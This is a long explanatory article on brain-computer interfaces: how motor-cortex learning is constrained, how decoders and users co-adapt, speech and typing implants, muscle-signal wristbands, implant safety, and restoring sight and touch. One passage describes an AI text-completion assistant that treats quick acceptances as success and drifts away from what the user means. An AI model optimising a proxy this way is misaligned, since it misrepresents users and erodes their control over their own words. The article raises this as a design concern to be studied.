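Neuroscientists call activity low-dimensional when a few numbers describe most of what a large group of neurons does together. Suppose electrodes record from three neurons, and the first and third share an input that makes them fire at the same rate. The neurons might fire at 10, 5 and 10 impulses per second at one moment, and 20, 12 and 20 at another, but never at 20, 12 and 3. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the rates at each moment would be a point, and all the points would lie on a flat sheet. The activity is two-dimensional because two numbers, the rate that neurons 1 and 3 share and the rate of neuron 2, are enough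 to locate any point on the sheet.

Suppose neurons 1 and 3 always fire together, and a decoder moves a cursor to the right whenever they fire faster. If an engineer changed the decoder so that the cursor moved right when neuron 2 fired faster, the user would only have to learn the new effect of a pattern they can already produce. If the engineer instead made the cursor move right when neuron 1 fired faster than neuron 3, the user would have to make those two neurons fire differently.

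*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that made both kinds of change with two monkeys. The researchers recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex and found that about ten numbers described most of the activity the electrodes shared. They called this ten-dimensional set of patterns the intrinsic manifold. It corresponds to the flat sheet in the three-neuron example.

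Each day, the monkey started with a decoder that suited its existing patterns, so it could steer a cursor to any of eight targets. After 250 to 400 trials, the researchers switched to a new decoder without warning and kept it for another 400 to 600 trials. Some of the new decoders used patterns within the manifold, and others required patterns outside it. According to NICHD, the US child health institute, Patrick Sadtler compared the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

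Both changes made the monkeys' control worse at first. Across 42 sessions with decoders inside the manifold, they regained good control within the session, but across 54 sessions with decoders outside it, they generally remained impaired. When the original decoder was restored, the monkeys were briefly clumsy after the inside-manifold sessions because they had to undo what they had learned. They showed no such clumsiness after the outside-manifold sessions, which suggests they had learned little or nothing.

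Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of decoder for other factors that could have made the outside ones harder: how badly they disrupted control at the start, how far they were from the original decoder, and how much individual neurons would have to change. The monkeys also didn't get better at learning new decoders over the course of the study.

This is consistent with Fetz's monkeys learning to control whichever cell he chose. Raising the rate of one cell leaves the others free to change with it, so a monkey could often succeed with a pattern of activity it already had. Sadtler's outside decoders depended on how dozens of signals varied in relation to one another.

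A few hundred trials in a day is also very little practice. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes a 2019 experiment in which Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys longer. They again recorded about 90 signals from the motor cortex, and used a decoder that required activity patterns the monkey didn't yet produce. After a week of practice with some coaching, the monkey could control the cursor using new patterns that appeared in the recordings. The researchers think extended practice builds new connections between cells.

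The manifold is therefore better understood as a limit on fast learning than as a permanent boundary. Oby's result is consistent with Makin and Krakauer's scepticism about cortical reorganisation, because the motor cortex was still controlling movement, though of an unfamiliar device. A week was enough to learn one cursor skill, but that doesn't show that a year would be enough to learn hundreds of independent controls.

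These constraints don't favour the muscles over the cortex either, because the motor cortex also drives the muscles, and a user who has to make unfamiliar finger movements may face a similar problem. Most people can't easily lift the ring finger while holding the others down, and pianists spend years learning to move their fingers independently. Byron Yu, who worked on Oby's experiment, gave playing the piano as an example of a skill that may require new patterns of brain activity. An output device at either site will be easiest to learn if it uses what the person can already do.

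### When the brain and the decoder both learn

The learning described so far doesn't require the decoder to change. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) had monkeys practise with a constant decoder and a stable set of cells. The monkeys developed a pattern of activity for controlling the device that they could readily recall later, and that learning something else didn't easily disrupt. In these respects it resembled an ordinary skill, such as riding a bicycle.

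A decoder is hard to keep constant outside the laboratory because electrodes don't pick up exactly the same activity every day, so its accuracy can fall within days. Engineers can correct for this by recalibrating the decoder, as they did daily in a typing experiment with T18, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. T18 attempted finger movements on both hands, and the decoder turned them into keystrokes with help from a language model. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that he typed 30 to 40 characters a minute at first and reached 110, or about 22 words, with practice. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed, even though it had more data to train on, so most of the extra speed probably came from T18.

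In co-adaptation, the user and the decoder adjust to each other. This can speed up learning, because neither has to make all the adjustments. It can also become unstable, because each is adjusting to something that keeps changing.

If a cursor veers 10 degrees to the left of where the user wants it to go, the user compensates by aiming 10 degrees further right. If the decoder makes the same correction at the same moment, the cursor veers 10 degrees to the right, and when both correct again, it swings back to the left. If the user corrects a fraction *u* of each error and the decoder a fraction *d*, the next error will be (1 − *u* − *d*) times the last one. When *u* and *d* are both 1, the error changes direction each time but never shrinks. When they add up to more than 2, it grows. But if the user corrects the whole error and the decoder only a tenth of it, the error falls to a tenth of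 its size at each step and soon disappears.

Real brains and decoders are much more complicated, but the example shows why it can help if one of them changes slowly. If engineers update the decoder once a day, the user can practice for several hours while it stays the same. Frequent updates can help when a decoder is very inaccurate, but they may also keep changing the relationship between action and result that the user is trying to learn.

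A decoder can cause problems even when the user controls the cursor well. Recent work on co-adaptation by Madduri and colleagues found that changing the decoder's behaviour altered how much effort users made, even when their performance hardly changed. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) uses that finding to introduce a related problem, neuroadaptive overfitting, in which AI assistance adapts to the wrong goal. Suppose a system offers to complete a user's sentences and counts every quick acceptance as a success. A tired user may accept sentences that only roughly match what they mean. The system then learns to offer more like them, and its scores improve while its output drifts further from the user's meaning.

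In the proposed remedy, "slow" and "fast" describe how readily the AI acts on its guesses, not the separate learning rates for the brain and the decoder that the title might suggest. A supervising program would take into account the clarity of the brain signal, the harm a mistake could do, and the user's fatigue and goals. It might finish an ordinary word at once, offer several options when the signal is unclear, and ask for confirmation before sending something important. To test this, researchers could keep the decoded brain signals the same, vary only the assistance, and measure how often people corrected the output and whether they regarded it as their own.

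Nagarajan presents no experiment, so it is unknown whether such a system would work. Frequent requests for confirmation could also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. But the concern is reasonable, particularly for someone who is still learning. People learn from their errors, so an assistant that quietly fixes every one leaves them less to learn from. A wristband that reads muscle signals and completes the wearer's sentences could cause the same problem without any electrodes in the brain.

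### Whether plasticity favours one route

A cortical interface can be useful before anyone has worked out the neural code. *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of designs. At one end, engineers fit a decoder to the brain's natural activity, and at the other, they choose a rule and let the user learn it through feedback. Fetz's monkeys learned such a rule, and Dadarlat's learned similarly to use signals sent into the brain.

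That removes one argument for wearables, because an engineer can supply the consistent signal Eagleman describes through an electrode as well as through a motor on the wrist.

*Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which macaques performed three tasks, including reaching for targets and tracking a moving one. They were guided by either vibration on the hand or microstimulation in the touch area of the cortex. This is good evidence that plasticity can support both learned sensory channels and brain implants, at least for simple cues. A control experiment that stimulated the posterior parietal cortex, farther back in the brain, didn't have the same success, so the choice of site still matters.

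These results do not show that a brain could learn an invented code spread over thousands of electrodes. The successful codes were simple, and the monkeys had clear feedback and extensive practice. More electrodes would increase the interface's capacity, but Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that the capacity a person can use may grow much more slowly. If the code is arbitrary, the user would also have more to learn with each electrode that adds a new signal.

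The case for using the senses must therefore rest on safety, cost and sufficient capacity. Safety and cost are strong reasons for a healthy person to prefer a wristband, provided it can do what they need. But a wristband, however safe and cheap, won't be enough for someone who needs more information than their senses can take in, or a faster way to respond than their muscles allow.

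## Reading intentions from the brain, the muscles and the voice

Casey Harrell, who has ALS and can no longer speak clearly, talks through electrodes in his brain at an average of 56 words per minute. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* names him. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. This is the best evidence so far that a device in the cortex can serve as an everyday output channel.

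### From brain activity to text

In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of Harrell's motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers. Suppose he tries to say the word "pear":

1. Each electrode measures voltage 30,000 times a second. Software filters out slow waves and very fast noise, leaving the range in which nerve impulses show up.
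2. The software counts a spike, the trace of an impulse in a nearby cell, whenever the voltage dips to 4.5 times its usual size. If an electrode's background signal is about 10 microvolts (millionths of a volt), a dip of 45 microvolts counts.
3. Every 20 milliseconds, the software adds up the spikes on each electrode and measures the signal's average power. That makes two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all. Engineers call these numbers features.
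4. A neural network, trained on sentences that Harrell attempted earlier, turns the features into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, for silence, and for a "blank" that means no new sound. It does this every 80 milliseconds. At Harrell's speed "pear" takes about a second, so the network produces about 13 sets of probabilities for a word with three sounds. The blanks fill the gaps, so nobody has to mark in the training data when each sound began.
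5. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English. Words appear on the screen as he goes. When he stops, a larger language model compares the best candidate sentences. This final step usually takes about two seconds, or five for a sentence of 20 words or more.
6. Harrell corrects the sentence if he wants to, rates its accuracy, and can have the computer read it aloud in an imitation of his old voice. The decoder trains on the sentences he marks as correct, which helps it keep up with slow changes in the signals.

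The electrodes take roughly eight million voltage readings for each word that reaches the screen.

### What the language model adds

"Pear" and "bear" differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate on the first sound. Harrell now mouths words without using his voice, which probably makes such pairs harder to tell apart. Suppose the network gives "b" a probability of 55% and "p" 45%. On that evidence alone, the decoder would print "bear". But if he has just said "I ate a ripe", the language model might give "pear" 100 times the probability of "bear". Combining the two estimates gives "pear" a weight of 0.45 × 100 = 45 and "bear" a weight of 0.55, so "pear" gets about 99% of the total.

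If Harrell had tried to joke about eating a ripe bear, the same multiplication would have produced the wrong word. The signal from Harrell's brain would have pointed to "bear", but the language model would have outweighed it.

An earlier implant, which decoded imagined handwriting, shows how much a language model can help. Physics World's *Mental handwriting brain computer interface turns neural signals into text* reports that 5.4% of characters were wrong without a language model and 0.89% with one. If errors fall at random, about 76% of five-letter words would be correct without the model and 96% with it. Most letters were therefore correct from the brain signal alone, but the language model made the text easy to read.

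Limiting the vocabulary also reduces errors. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a speech implant that got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

The drawback is that the remaining errors read like English. One of Harrell's decoded sentences was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He rated it mostly correct, so at least one word was wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

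### Speed and accuracy since 2017

Dennis DeGray, the BrainGate volunteer, set a record of eight correct words per minute in about 2017 by steering a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, according to Regalado. He later reached 18 by imagining writing letters by hand. *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (Willett, Avansino and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method. Each letter has its own sequence of strokes, which a decoder can distinguish more easily than short, straight movements towards neighbouring keys.

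Speech is faster than handwriting, and in 2023 two teams reported speech implants in Nature. Both implants got about a quarter of the words wrong with their largest vocabularies. The faster one recorded from the surface of the brain and produced 78 words per minute, but from a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares that speed with 36 words per minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation.

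Harrell's implant then made speech decoding accurate. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, published in 2024, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on his first day, after 30 minutes of recordings. With a 125,000-word vocabulary and more training, he sustained 97.5% accuracy, though at only 32 words per minute.

| Year | What the user attempts | Words per minute | Errors | Vocabulary |
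|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Steering a cursor over a keyboard | 8 | Only correct words counted | Letter by letter |
| 2021 | Handwriting | 18 | 5.4% of characters before autocorrect | Letter by letter |
| 2023 | Speech, electrodes in the cortex | 62 | 23.8% of words | 125,000 words |
| 2023 | Speech, electrodes on the cortex | 78 | 25% of words | 1,024 words |
| 2024 | Speech | 32 | 2.5% of words | 125,000 words |
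| 2025 | Finger typing | 22 | 1.6% of words | Letter by letter |
| 2026 | Voiced speech, copying sentences | 31 | Under 1% of words | 125,000 words |
| 2026 | Silent speech, copying sentences | 50 | 3.5% of words | 125,000 words |

The finger-typing result came from T18, the paralysed man whose speed rose with practice. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* reports that a second participant, who has ALS, also used the system, and that calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

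Harrell's speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50, without any new electrodes, after he switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. His best alternatives had been using a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words per minute, and relying on people who had learned to interpret his speech, at 6.8.

Card and colleagues' two most impressive figures, 56 words per minute and 99% accuracy, come from different tasks. Harrell averaged 56 words per minute in his own conversations at home, where 53% of sentences came out exactly right, 13% needed his corrections, 26% were mostly correct and about 8% were wrong. He reached 99% accuracy when copying sentences off a screen. When he copied silently, accuracy was 96.5%. At that rate, a sentence of average length, 11 words, would be perfect about 68% of the time. Conversation was therefore harder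 to decode than copying, though the comparison is rough because sentence lengths vary and errors tend to cluster.

Waiting for a finished sentence also makes conversation awkward, so some newer systems turn brain activity directly into sound. In 2025 a UC Berkeley and UCSF team produced nearly immediate speech from electrodes on the brain's surface, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Voice AI Streams Natural Speech for People with Paralysis*. A UC Davis team did something similar that year with Harrell's implant, but listeners understood only about 60% of the words. Immediate speech leaves a language model little time to use the rest of the sentence. The University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0* describes a newer UC Davis decoder that predicts the sound of the voice and the speech sounds together to make the words clearer.

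Conversation also involves gestures. *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* (Stoddard, 2026) describes an implant that decodes speech and gestures at the same time and uses both to animate a figure on a screen.

### Attempted speech and private thought

The electrodes in Harrell's implant are in a brain area that controls the mouth and face, and its decoder learned from his attempts to talk, so it doesn't need to read his private thoughts. Even his silent speech involves moving his facial muscles. If he thinks about lunch without trying to say anything, he doesn't produce the signal the decoder was built for.

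Researchers can also decode some inner speech, the words people say in their heads. In 2022 Wandelt and colleagues recorded from an area behind the motor cortex and distinguished eight such words with 91% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing, according to research notes by Andy Matuschak. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary with up to 74% accuracy. They recorded from the motor cortex, where inner speech resembled a weaker version of attempted speech.

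Kunz's team also asked people to count shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, and could decode some of the numbers from their brain activity. A speech implant could therefore reveal words that its user didn't mean to say. The team tested two safeguards. In one, they trained the decoder to ignore inner speech. In the other, they kept the decoder switched off until the user imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

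Companies are also working on inner speech. Paradromics (2026), which makes a wireless implant with electrodes in the cortex, found distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first long-term participant, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease. She received the implant in June 2026 and has used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that a patient in Neuralink's VOICE trial produced audible words from imagined speech, but detailed data are still to come.

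These results concern words, mostly ones that participants deliberately imagined. To train a decoder, researchers need to know what the person was thinking at each moment, so they show the person a sentence on a screen. They have no similar way to label a half-formed plan or a vague sense of unease. Speech implants therefore offer little evidence that an implant could let people send ideas faster than they can put them into words, because these implants work by identifying words.

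### Hands, voices and muscle signals

Healthy people can already produce text quickly. They type at 36 words per minute on a phone, many reach about 50 on a full-size keyboard, and fast typists exceed 100. Dictation is nearly as fast as speech, though fixing mistakes may take up some of the time saved.

Meta has developed a wristband that reads muscle signals. An impulse from the spinal cord sets off electrical activity in many muscle fibres at once. This in effect amplifies the nerve's signal, so electrodes on the skin can detect it without surgery. The wearer can pinch to click or write on a table with an imaginary pen.

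The main difficulty is that people's arms differ and the band never sits in exactly the same place. *Electromyographic typing gesture classification dataset for neurotechnological human-machine interfaces* recorded muscle signals from 19 people as they typed. Even simple programs could identify the keys fairly well within a session, but they were much less accurate across days or people. Meta dealt with this by training its decoder on data from thousands of people, so a new user can start without calibration.

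In Nature in 2025, Meta's researchers reported that people whose data had not been used to train the decoder wrote at a median of 20.9 words per minute and made 0.88 gestures per second in a test of simple commands. Further training on a particular person's signals improved the handwriting decoder's performance by 16%.

DeGray's handwriting implant is closely comparable to Meta's wristband because both decode the movements of writing. The implant, which reads them from the cortex, reached 18 words per minute, and the wristband reached about 21. DeGray was paralysed and Meta's participants weren't, so this isn't a fair test of the two technologies. But the results give a healthy person no reason to have surgery in order to enter text by handwriting.

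Harrell's 56 words per minute is faster than most people type on a phone and similar to ordinary typing on a keyboard, but only about a third of the speed of conversation. His decoder depends on the brain activity that would normally move his mouth, and in a healthy person that activity already produces speech at 160 words per minute. To be faster than talking, an implant would have to decode words that people imagine faster than they can say them, or use a signal other than speech. Nobody has yet shown that either can produce text that fast.

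An implant could still let a healthy person compose text silently while their hands are full. That would be convenient, but sensors on the face might also detect silent mouthing.

Even Harrell controls most of the system's menus with his eyes, which a camera tracks, rather than with his electrodes. In a test with large on-screen targets, he was about 50% faster with his eyes than with his brain-controlled cursor. With small targets, the cursor was more than three times as fast, so he uses it to work on his own computer.

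### Whether AI can make up for poor recordings

Paradromics' *Why AI can't overcome low-resolution BCI data* (2026) argues that better AI can't make up for a weak recording. It distinguishes systems limited by their model, which better software could improve, from systems limited by information, where the recording lacks what the task requires. It compares electrodes inside the cortex to microphones among a stadium crowd, and electrodes on the brain's surface or in its blood vessels to microphones in the car park, where adding more mostly records the same roar.

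Paradromics' argument favours the implant it is developing, whose electrodes go inside the cortex, but the principle is sound. If a recording looks identical whether someone means "yes" or "no", software can only guess from the context. Paradromics says that implants in blood vessels allow only three or four words per minute, and that AI would have to predict nearly every word to reach the speed of normal speech. The result might sound fluent, but the user would have chosen very little of it.

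It is harder to know when a system has reached that limit, because the recordings may contain information that the software misses, as happened with two implants. With the same 256 electrodes, Harrell's accuracy rose from 97.5% in 2024 to 99.2% in the best tests of 2026, cutting errors by about two thirds. Card and colleagues credit a new type of neural network for much of the improvement, though they didn't formally compare it with the old one. Retraining the handwriting implant's network on all the available data reduced its error rate from 0.89% to 0.17%.

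The two speech implants from 2023 offer some support for Paradromics' view of surface electrodes. Their error rates were similar, but the one inside the cortex chose from about 120 times as many words, which is a much harder task. However, each team tested only one person, and the two people had different conditions, so factors other than the electrodes could explain part of the gap.

Paradromics also claims that bandwidth increases in proportion to the number of electrodes inside the cortex. Its evidence is a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound. This rate measures the interface's capacity, but it is weak evidence of how much faster a person could communicate, because the sheep were hearing sounds, not trying to express anything.

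Many paralysed people still have faint muscle activity, even where they can't move. *MyoGestic* describes a bracelet with 32 electrodes that decodes such signals in people with damage to the nervous system. The company is therefore too pessimistic when it says that wristbands won't work for people with paralysis because there is no muscle signal. A wristband would be no use to someone who has lost every muscle signal, and an implant may be that person's only option.

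### How many people have implants, and what surgery risks

Published figures usually count everyone who has ever received an implant, including people who have since died or had it removed. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Another review counted 214 because it included different kinds of study. Neuralink, which implanted its first participant in 2024, reported in January 2026 that it had 21 people in its trials. Adding them to the 67 gives 88, but the current total must be higher because Neuralink and other companies have kept enrolling people.

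The best safety record comes from BrainGate, which followed 14 people for a combined 33 years. Investigators recorded 68 device-related problems. Six were serious, about one for every five and a half years of use. About half involved irritated skin around the incision or the connector on the head, a part that newer wireless implants don't have. No infection deep in the head required intravenous antibiotics, a hospital stay or removal of the device.

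That last result offers only limited reassurance. Even if 4% of patients developed such an infection, there would be a 56% chance that nobody in a 14-person trial would get one.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't show which type of implant is safest or provide a reliable complication rate. Trials define complications differently, and several papers may describe the same patient. Doctors also have no good way to see small changes around an electrode while it is in use. Researchers who examined 980 electrodes after two and a half to six years in three people's brains found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips.

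Implants in blood vessels can be placed without opening the skull. In a trial with four people, none had a blocked vessel after a year, but they had to take drugs to prevent clots. A year is also too short to know what happens to the vessel wall.

An implant can also stop helping a patient without any obvious fault in the device. One woman in Utrecht used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Eventually she could no longer control it reliably, although nobody found a technical problem.

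Vance reports that to fit a Neuralink implant, a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews electrode threads into the cortex. DeGray's surgeon, Jaimie Henderson, estimated an infection rate at which 30 to 50 of every 1,000 healthy customers would get an infection. For electrodes placed on the brain's surface, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives a 1% to 3% risk of infection and up to a 4% risk of bleeding that causes symptoms. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* warns that scar tissue can stick to the electrodes, so removing an old implant may tear the brain or cause bleeding, and that the industry has no agreed removal procedure.

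Healthy people might have fewer of some complications than trial participants. Two BrainGate participants had seizures after surgery, but both had earlier brain injuries and had either missed doses of a preventive drug or never received it. But a healthy person has more function to lose. Electrodes can injure small blood vessels as they enter the cortex, and the usual targets are the areas that control the hands and mouth. Minor damage there may never be noticeable in someone who is already paralysed, but it could be in a pianist or a teacher. Trials in paralysed people can't measure how often that would happen.

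## Sending sight and touch into the brain

Speech implants carry information out of the brain. The best evidence about sending information in comes from attempts to restore lost senses, because researchers have tried both routes for the same purpose. A blind person can receive a camera's images through electrodes in the brain or as sounds through headphones, and researchers can compare what each method lets the person do.

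### Spots of light

When an electrode sends a small pulse into the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that handles sight, the person usually sees a spot of light called a phosphene. In 1968 Brindley and Lewin put electrodes on the right side of a blind woman's visual cortex, and she saw light on her left, according to the review *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*.

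The light appeared on her left because each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the view. Within each half, neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, as on a map. People who go blind later in life keep this map for years, as Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues (2022) note in *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex*.

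An obvious design, treating each electrode as a pixel, has mostly failed. To show someone the letter Z, an engineer would stimulate all the electrodes that lie along a Z on the map. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated five electrodes at once in one participant, who saw two large spots instead of the expected five.

Adding electrodes to the visual cortex doesn't always add spots of light, or phosphenes, partly because the current spreads and nearby spots merge. Bosking's team studied 11 sighted people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain while doctors investigated their epilepsy. Two electrodes less than 4 millimetres apart tended to produce a single phosphene. At that spacing, a patch of cortex measuring 40 by 40 millimetres has room for only 121 separate spots, in an 11 × 11 grid, however many electrodes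 it holds.

When the researchers stimulated three electrodes together, people saw much the same arrangement of spots each time, but its position, angle, and size could change. Participants could tell some arrangements apart but didn't see recognisable shapes.

A third problem is that stimulation doesn't resemble natural activity. Seeing a letter T normally activates cells that respond to vertical and horizontal lines. An electrode activates every cell around it, including those that respond to slanted lines, and Beauchamp's team thinks this may make shapes harder to see.

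### Tracing letters on the cortex

Beauchamp's team avoided some of these problems by drawing shapes one point at a time. If someone presses several pegs into your palm in the shape of a Z, you feel a blob, but if they trace a Z with one finger, you recognise it immediately. The researchers traced shapes on the visual cortex in the same way, by stimulating electrodes in sequence. They could also make a phosphene appear between the usual spots of two neighbouring electrodes by splitting the current between them.

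Sighted and blind participants both recognised letters without training when the electrodes traced the shapes. One blind participant, with six electrodes, named the correct shape in 37 of 40 trials, with four possible shapes. Another, with five electrodes, was correct in 14 of 15 trials with five possible shapes, even though that person's implant needed about ten seconds to trace each one. The researchers couldn't measure how much better tracing was than stimulating all the electrodes at once, because the second method never produced a letter they could score.

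The first of these participants also took a speed test with 86 shapes a minute, but the only shapes were a line moving up and a line moving down. The participant got 26 of 30 right, which is about 0.6 bits per second. A slower test with three shapes gave about 0.5 bits per second.

An older approach was about as fast. In the 1970s a blind volunteer with a cortical implant learned to read "visual braille", in which each letter is a pattern of separate phosphenes. He could identify any letter of the alphabet, reading 30 characters a minute with 85% accuracy. The patterns didn't have to look like letters, because he had learned what they stood for.

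Tracing each shape takes time, so a moving object would be hard to show, as Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*.

### Electrodes inside the visual cortex

Fernández's team used electrodes that penetrate the cortex. These need far less current than surface electrodes, so they activate a smaller area. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex*, had already found that monkeys could perceive shapes when such electrodes were active at the same time. But monkeys can't describe what they see. *Think different*, a white paper from the maker of The vOICe, a rival system that turns images into sound, suggests that monkeys who identified letters this way may only have learned to match each pattern to one of 16 answers.

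The participant in the Fernández study, a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years, could describe what she saw. For six months she had 96 electrodes in a patch of visual cortex less than 4 millimetres across, and 88 of them produced phosphenes.

Like many blind people, she already saw spontaneous flashes of light, and at first she couldn't distinguish them from the ones the implant caused. Learning to tell them apart took two months of almost daily sessions. After that, she detected 947 of 1,000 pulses and reported a phosphene in only 23 of 500 trials without a pulse.

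Spots still often merged when the researchers stimulated two electrodes at the same time, and she saw two spots only 24% of the time. When they left more than a quarter of a second between the pulses, she saw two spots at least 90% of the time, even with electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart.

With up to 16 electrodes active at once, she recognised a few letters, including i, L, C, V and O. The researchers never produced the whole alphabet, and many of their patterns didn't look like letters to her. In one case they stimulated two separate groups of electrodes and she unexpectedly saw an L. The cortical map was accurate enough to predict roughly where phosphenes would appear, but too irregular at this scale to predict the shape they would form together.

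She improved greatly with practice, as her brain learned a code that the engineers had only partly got right. She could tell a large O from a small one on the first few trials, reached at least 90% accuracy after about 70 trials, and eventually made no mistakes.

### Blindsight and other current trials

Neuralink's planned visual implant, Blindsight, would receive images wirelessly from a camera and stimulate the visual cortex. In June 2025 Musk said the first implants would come within six to twelve months, but that deadline has passed, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight* that in November 2026 Musk called the device "ready from an engineering standpoint" and said the company was waiting for regulators.

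A month later he again promised the first implant soon, without giving a date. Neuralink had released no results from people by 3 December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision*. The US Food and Drug Administration named Blindsight a "Breakthrough Device" in 2024, which can speed up its review but doesn't allow the company to sell it.

Musk also says that Blindsight will work for people who "have never seen", a claim repeated in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. The vOICe's white paper disputes this, saying that stimulation has never produced visual sensations in people born totally blind, and that some Braille readers who went blind early felt touches on their fingers when researchers stimulated the visual cortex. If so, an electrode's effect depends on what that part of the brain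 has learned to do, and no choice of electrode will make up for sight that never developed. Researchers have begun to study the question directly, and The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026) lists recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of a participant who went blind early in life.

A less famous implant, the ICVP, is further along. Surgeons at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago have given it to three blind people, most recently in an operation announced in October 2026. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the third participant received 34 wireless stimulators with 544 electrodes. None of the three has had lasting medical side effects so far. The team compares the resulting vision to looking through the holes of a colander, and is still testing whether the implant helps people with everyday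 tasks.

Fernández's team cites estimates that about 700 electrodes could give a blind person enough vision to move around. The ICVP is approaching that number, but the number is a useful target only if most of the electrodes add a spot the user can distinguish from the others.

### An implant in the eye

PRIMA, a retinal implant from Science Corporation, falls between the two routes because it requires surgery on the eye rather than the brain. It is for people with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina but leaves many of the cells behind them alive. A camera on a pair of glasses captures an image, which the glasses project into the eye as infrared light. A chip 2 millimetres wide under the retina turns the light into electrical pulses, which activate the surviving cells. The signal then travels through the rest of the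 retina and the optic nerve as usual.

The main trial's results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025. Of 32 people who completed a year with the implant, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. They could use the glasses' zoom during the test, so their sight of a whole scene hadn't improved as much. In July 2026, Science Corporation received approval to sell an eye implant in Europe, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026).

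PRIMA has 378 pixels, fewer than the ICVP has electrodes, yet its users can read letters and words. The comparison isn't fair to the ICVP, because PRIMA's participants had a milder kind of blindness and kept their side vision. But the results fit the idea that a signal is easier to use when it enters early in the visual pathway, because the retina and brain can process it much as they process ordinary sight. An eye implant needs a working optic nerve, though, which the woman in the Fernández study no longer had.

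### Restoring touch

Implants have had more success with touch. In 2021 a team at the University of Pittsburgh reported an experiment with a man paralysed by a spinal injury who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. He had practised for about two years, relying on sight alone. The researchers then connected sensors in the robot's fingers to electrodes in the area of his cortex that handles touch. When the robot's index finger pressed on an object, he felt it in his own index finger, and a firmer grip produced a stronger sensation.

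He had to pick up objects and move them to a platform, or pour water from one cup into another. With touch, the median time for a successful attempt fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Almost all of the improvement came from grasping, which took 4.6 seconds instead of 13.3 because he no longer had to check by eye whether the hand had a good hold. He finished 15 attempts with touch in under five seconds, which counts as normal speed on this test, compared with only one of 108 attempts without it.

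He did the sessions with touch first, so extra practice can't explain why he was faster in them. He completed about as many attempts without touch, which means touch made him faster but didn't make new tasks possible.

The team argued that he improved at once because the sensation was intuitive, and that he would have had to learn a substitute signal, such as a vibration on skin he could still feel. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. He might have learned a signal as simple as a buzz on the neck whenever the robot touched something in an afternoon. Testing the implant against such a buzz would have been the most useful comparison for anyone choosing between the two routes.

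Contact and pressure are only a small part of touch. Valle, Alamari and colleagues tried to add edges and movement in *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human cortex* (*Science*, 2025). In two people with spinal injuries, they first mapped where on the hand each electrode produced a sensation. They then stimulated the brain through three electrodes whose patches of skin lay in a line. Both participants reported feeling an edge, although nobody had told them what to expect. When asked whether the patches ran along the finger, across it or in no particular line, one was right 85% of the time and the other 65%, compared with 33% for guessing.

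To create a sense of movement, the researchers stimulated neighbouring patches one after another. The participants felt something sliding across the skin and identified which of four directions it moved in on 76% and 78% of trials. This worked only if the pause between patches was no longer than half a second. With longer pauses they felt separate taps, as people do with real touches on the skin.

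One participant could also distinguish patterns across several fingers that felt like holding a pen, a can or a ball, with 79% accuracy.

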